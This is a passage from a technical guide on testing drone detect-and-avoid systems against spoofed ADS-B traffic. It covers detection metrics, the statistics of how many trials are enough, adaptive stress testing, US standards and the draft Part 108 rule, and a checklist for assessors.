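The engineer should measure the probability of detection for each size and direction of error. A distance check, for example, catches much smaller errors towards the drone than to the side. One average for both would depend mostly on how many errors of each kind the test included. Sudden jumps and slow drifts also need separate results.

Detection must come early enough before closest approach for the aircraft to react and manoeuvre. With the earlier allowance of 38 seconds for this, detection 45 seconds before closest approach leaves seven seconds to spare, while detection at 30 seconds comes eight seconds too late. The share of encounters in which detection came in time is more useful than the average delay, which can be misleading. If detection takes three seconds in nine runs out of ten and 40 seconds in the tenth, the average is 6.7 seconds, well within the 17 available,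 yet one run in ten fails. Runs with no detection have to count as late.

The engineer should count false rejections per flight hour, compare the rate with the budget of one in 1,000 hours, and record how long each rejection lasts. A 20-second rejection does little harm if the helicopter is 10 miles away, but if it is one mile away and closing at 180 knots, the rejection lasts until the aircraft meet.

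The final measure is collision risk. Simulations usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues estimate that such an event has a less than 10% chance of being an actual collision. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A system that cuts the risk by a factor of 8 has a risk ratio of 0.125.

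Lipkis, Lee and colleagues used limits of 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically for small drones in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*. That zone has about 670 times less volume than the one set by the usual limits of 500 feet and 100 feet, so an assessor should compare only results that use the same definition. The simulator must also score every encounter using the true positions of the aircraft, because flying through a ghost aircraft is harmless, but an aircraft could hit a building while avoiding one.

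The engineer has to measure collision risk with the filter on and off, both under attack and in normal flight. Suppose a million simulated encounters of each kind produce these numbers of near collisions:

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 100 | 110 |
| Under attack | 400 | 150 |

The filter prevents 250 near collisions under attack but causes 10 in normal traffic, because it sometimes rejects a real aircraft. It reduces the overall risk only if more than about 3.8% of encounters involve an attack. If the simulator used different random encounters for each column, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 10. Running the same encounters with the filter on and off removes much of that variation.

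Classification accuracy, the share of tracks that a check labels correctly, is a poor substitute for these measures. If one track in 1,000 is false, a check that accepts everything is 99.9% accurate. Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, so deleting a real helicopter's track one mile ahead counts the same as accepting a false track 20 miles away. It also ignores timing, so a correct label counts even if it arrives after the aircraft have passed each other or collided.

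### How many tests are enough

If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean trials still allow with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Running 300 trials without a failure supports a failure rate below about 1%, which is just enough for the 99% detection rate in the example requirement. But those trials cover only one kind of attack. Testing six sizes of error in three directions, each as a jump and as a drift, makes 36 combinations, or nearly 11,000 trials at 300 trials each. That is too many to fly, but software can replay them from recordings.

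A good check can also fail such a strict test. If its true detection rate is 99.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing the minimum 299 trials for this requirement without a miss. The engineer could instead allow one miss in 473 trials for the same confidence. The engineer must fix the number of trials and permitted misses in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence figure.

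The trials must also be independent. If 300 trials consist of 10 offsets on each of 30 flights, and the result depends mainly on the flight, they provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

By the same reasoning, we need about 3,000 flight hours without a false rejection to support a rate below one in 1,000 hours. That is 125 days of continuous recording, which is feasible for a fleet.

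Collision rates are far lower. Katz and colleagues give about one mid-air collision per 4 million flight hours for US general aviation, and one per 650 million for jet airliners worldwide. To show from flight hours alone that a drone collides no more often than general aviation aircraft, an operator would need 12 million hours without a collision. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying 10 hours a day, would take 33 years to fly that long. Matching the airliner rate would take almost 2 billion hours, equal to 26 years of the world's jet traffic.

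Simulation makes the problem manageable by splitting the risk into parts that an engineer can measure. Suppose a drone near a spoofing source meets one false track every 100 hours, the checks accept 1% of false tracks, one accepted track in 1,000 leads to a near collision, and one near collision in 10 is a collision. The resulting rate is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 in 100 million per flight hour.

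About 3,000 simulated encounters without a collision would support the one-in-1,000 figure. Those encounters have to use false tracks that passed the checks, since these may well be the most misleading ones. An attacker who can make every false track pass raises the 1% to 100% and the overall rate to one collision per million hours, four times the rate for general aviation. The result therefore depends heavily on which attacker the engineer assumes.

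Random simulation has trouble with very rare events too. Katz and colleagues note that estimating a one-in-a-billion probability takes billions of encounters. Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting for this. Suppose all near collisions come from one type of encounter that accounts for 1 in 10,000 encounters in real traffic. If an engineer simulates 100,000 encounters and makes half of them this type, each near collision is weighted by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Fifty near collisions then give a probability of 50 × 0.0002/100,000, or one in 10 million. Ordinary sampling would need about 500 million encounters to produce 50 near collisions.

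### Letting a simulated attacker search for failures

Importance sampling requires an estimate of how often each event occurs. Testers can estimate this for sensor noise and pilot behaviour, but attackers choose what to do, so past frequencies are a poor guide. For attacks, it makes more sense to search for the ones that work.

Adaptive stress testing is a search method of this kind. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning to look for the most likely way a system could fail. In an ordinary simulation, a random number generator decides how the helicopter accelerates and how large each measurement error is. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program makes these choices. If p(xₜ) is the probability of its choice at step t, it looks for the sequence with the largest

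log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)

among those that end in a near collision. A sequence that ends without one receives a penalty that grows with the miss distance, which guides the program towards closer encounters.

When the errors follow a bell curve, an error of z standard deviations lowers the sum by z²/2. Ten errors of one standard deviation lower it by 5, and a single error of four standard deviations lowers it by 8. If both sequences end in a near collision, the first is about 20 times (e³) as likely. The search will therefore often find a run of small errors, which resembles the slow drift that is hard to detect with a residual test.

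In a NASA study, Lipkis and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. Independent testers could use the search because it did not require knowledge of the system's design. A deep learning algorithm did significantly better than an earlier tree search. The team varied the aircraft's dynamics and coordination, and sorted the near collisions they found into broad categories for the developers. Such a search finds ways the system can fail but does not measure how often they occur. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, later used an adversarial learner to guide the sampling, again on ACAS sXu.

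The NASA study's abstract does not mention spoofing. An engineer could test a spoofing defence by letting the search choose the false reports as well. The simulated attacker would score points when the drone nearly hits a real aircraft and lose points when the filter rejects a report in time.

The simulated attacker has to know the filter, or the test will mostly measure how well the filter handles clumsy attacks. If a filter accepts jumps of up to 177 metres and the attacker picks a jump at random between 0 and 2,000 metres, the filter catches about 91% of the attacks. An attacker who knows the limit stays well below it, and the filter catches almost none of those attacks. Real attackers may know a lot about the system, because standards bodies publish the ACAS X logic as computer code and anyone can read PX4's source.

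The simulated attacker's other powers should match those the requirement assumes. If the simulated attacker can control signal timing but the requirement assumes that real ones cannot, the search will keep finding failures that the drone was never meant to prevent. After each fix, the engineer should run the search again from the beginning, since the attacker may find a way around the fix. A search that finds no failures is encouraging, but Katz and colleagues point out that stress testing gives no guarantees.

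### What standards and rules ask for in December 2026

RTCA and ASTM publish the main US standards for detect and avoid. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (DO-365, 2020) covers larger drones. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (F3442, 2023) sets the safety targets for smaller ones, and its *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (F3705-25, 2025) explains how to test against them. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would set the rules for flying beyond the operator's sight.

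| Document | Status | Applies to | Deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTCA DO-365 | 2020 edition inactive; a newer one dates from September 2022 | Drones in controlled airspace and on longer flights above 400 feet | Not mentioned in the 2020 scope |
| ASTM F3442 | Published, 2023 edition | Drones up to 25 feet across and slower than 100 knots, avoiding crewed aircraft | Not mentioned in the scope |
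| ASTM F3705-25 | Active | Tests for the same drones | Not mentioned in the scope |
| Part 108 | Final rule under review | Mostly low-level flights beyond the operator's sight | General cybersecurity duty; unclear for false broadcasts |

DO-365 excludes small drones below 400 feet, and the onboard sensors it specifies could weigh 50 pounds or more, so the delivery drone would fall under the ASTM documents. Under the ASTM guide, engineers check the models with flights, then calculate the risk ratios in simulation. They can extend this procedure to spoofing by adding false reports to the simulation. Otherwise, a good risk ratio only shows how well the drone avoids traffic when its traffic data is not spoofed.

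The law gives the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final Part 108 rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under White House review on 3 December. According to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026), the FAA did not make the rule's contents public when it submitted the rule. Until the rule is final, operators need waivers or exemptions.

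The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) describes a proposal that would require drones to yield to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position. A drone that cannot recognise a spoofed aircraft would have to yield to it as well. The notice includes seven questions for the public about devices that make aircraft electronically visible, such as whether the devices can warn the user of a malfunction, but none of them covers how a receiver should tell a true broadcast from a false one.

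Part 108 would also require manufacturers to protect drones from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", according to *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The term covers malware and the effects of external systems but excludes jamming. A false ADS-B broadcast might count as an external effect, but an attacker can send one without access to the drone's computers, so a manufacturer could argue that the duty does not apply. Operators would have to report loss of control or unauthorised access within 96 hours. A ghost aircraft that only diverts a drone from its route may involve neither, so the FAA might never learn of the attack.

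The proposed requirement to detect aircraft that don't broadcast may help indirectly. FAA officials told GAO that a second sensor would still be available during GPS spoofing. But a drone can carry a radar to find silent aircraft and never use it to check broadcasts, so an assessor should ask whether the software compares the broadcasts with the radar data.

Katz and colleagues regard the move from TCAS's rules to ACAS X's tables as a significant step for regulators, and they expect neural network controllers to need new certification processes that consider the whole system around them. For the drone, that system includes the checks on its traffic data. Before testing, a manufacturer would benefit from agreeing with the authority on what evidence it will accept.

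In their January 2026 survey, Ghazanfari and colleagues found no globally standardised way to validate Mode S or ADS-B messages within the time and compatibility limits of commercial avionics. ICAO rules on active interrogation do require a check of ADS-B positions, but that check relies on Mode S replies, which, like ADS-B messages, carry no proof of origin. The survey also found that validation of ACAS X uses normal encounters and leaves out maliciously designed ones, and that few public, vendor-neutral trials have measured how well ADS-B withstands attack in dense urban traffic. A certificate of compliance is therefore not enough to show that a drone can handle spoofed data.

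### A checklist for an assessor

1. **Requirement.** It names the strongest attacker, the smallest error the drone must catch, the time allowed and the permitted rate of false rejections.
2. **Independence.** The manufacturer has traced every value used for validation to the instrument that measured it, and has listed the causes that could make two checks fail together.
3. **Acceptance region.** A map shows which false positions and altitudes still pass, at several distances and in every direction.
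4. **False rejections.** The count comes from uncleaned recordings that played no part in setting the thresholds, with enough hours to support the claimed rate.
5. **Detection.** Results are separate for each size, direction and type of error, and include the number of independent trials.
6. **Timing.** The manufacturer reports how often detection left enough time to manoeuvre, and counts missed attacks as late.
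7. **Collision risk.** There are results with the filter on and off, under attack and in normal flight, all based on true positions.
8. **Informed attacker.** A search that knew the filter tried to defeat it, and the manufacturer repeated the search after the last change.
9. **Response.** When a check fails, the avoidance logic stops using the rejected position but continues to avoid the aircraft. The tests include a real helicopter whose address an attacker is also using.
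10. **Lost data.** The tests cover interference with the drone's own GNSS receiver, a failed data link and an aircraft in the radar's blind spot.
11. **Flights.** The results match predictions that the engineer wrote down beforehand, or the manufacturer has corrected the simulation and run it again.
12. **Changes.** The tested software is the version that will fly, and the operator logs rejected reports in service and knows which updates require new tests.
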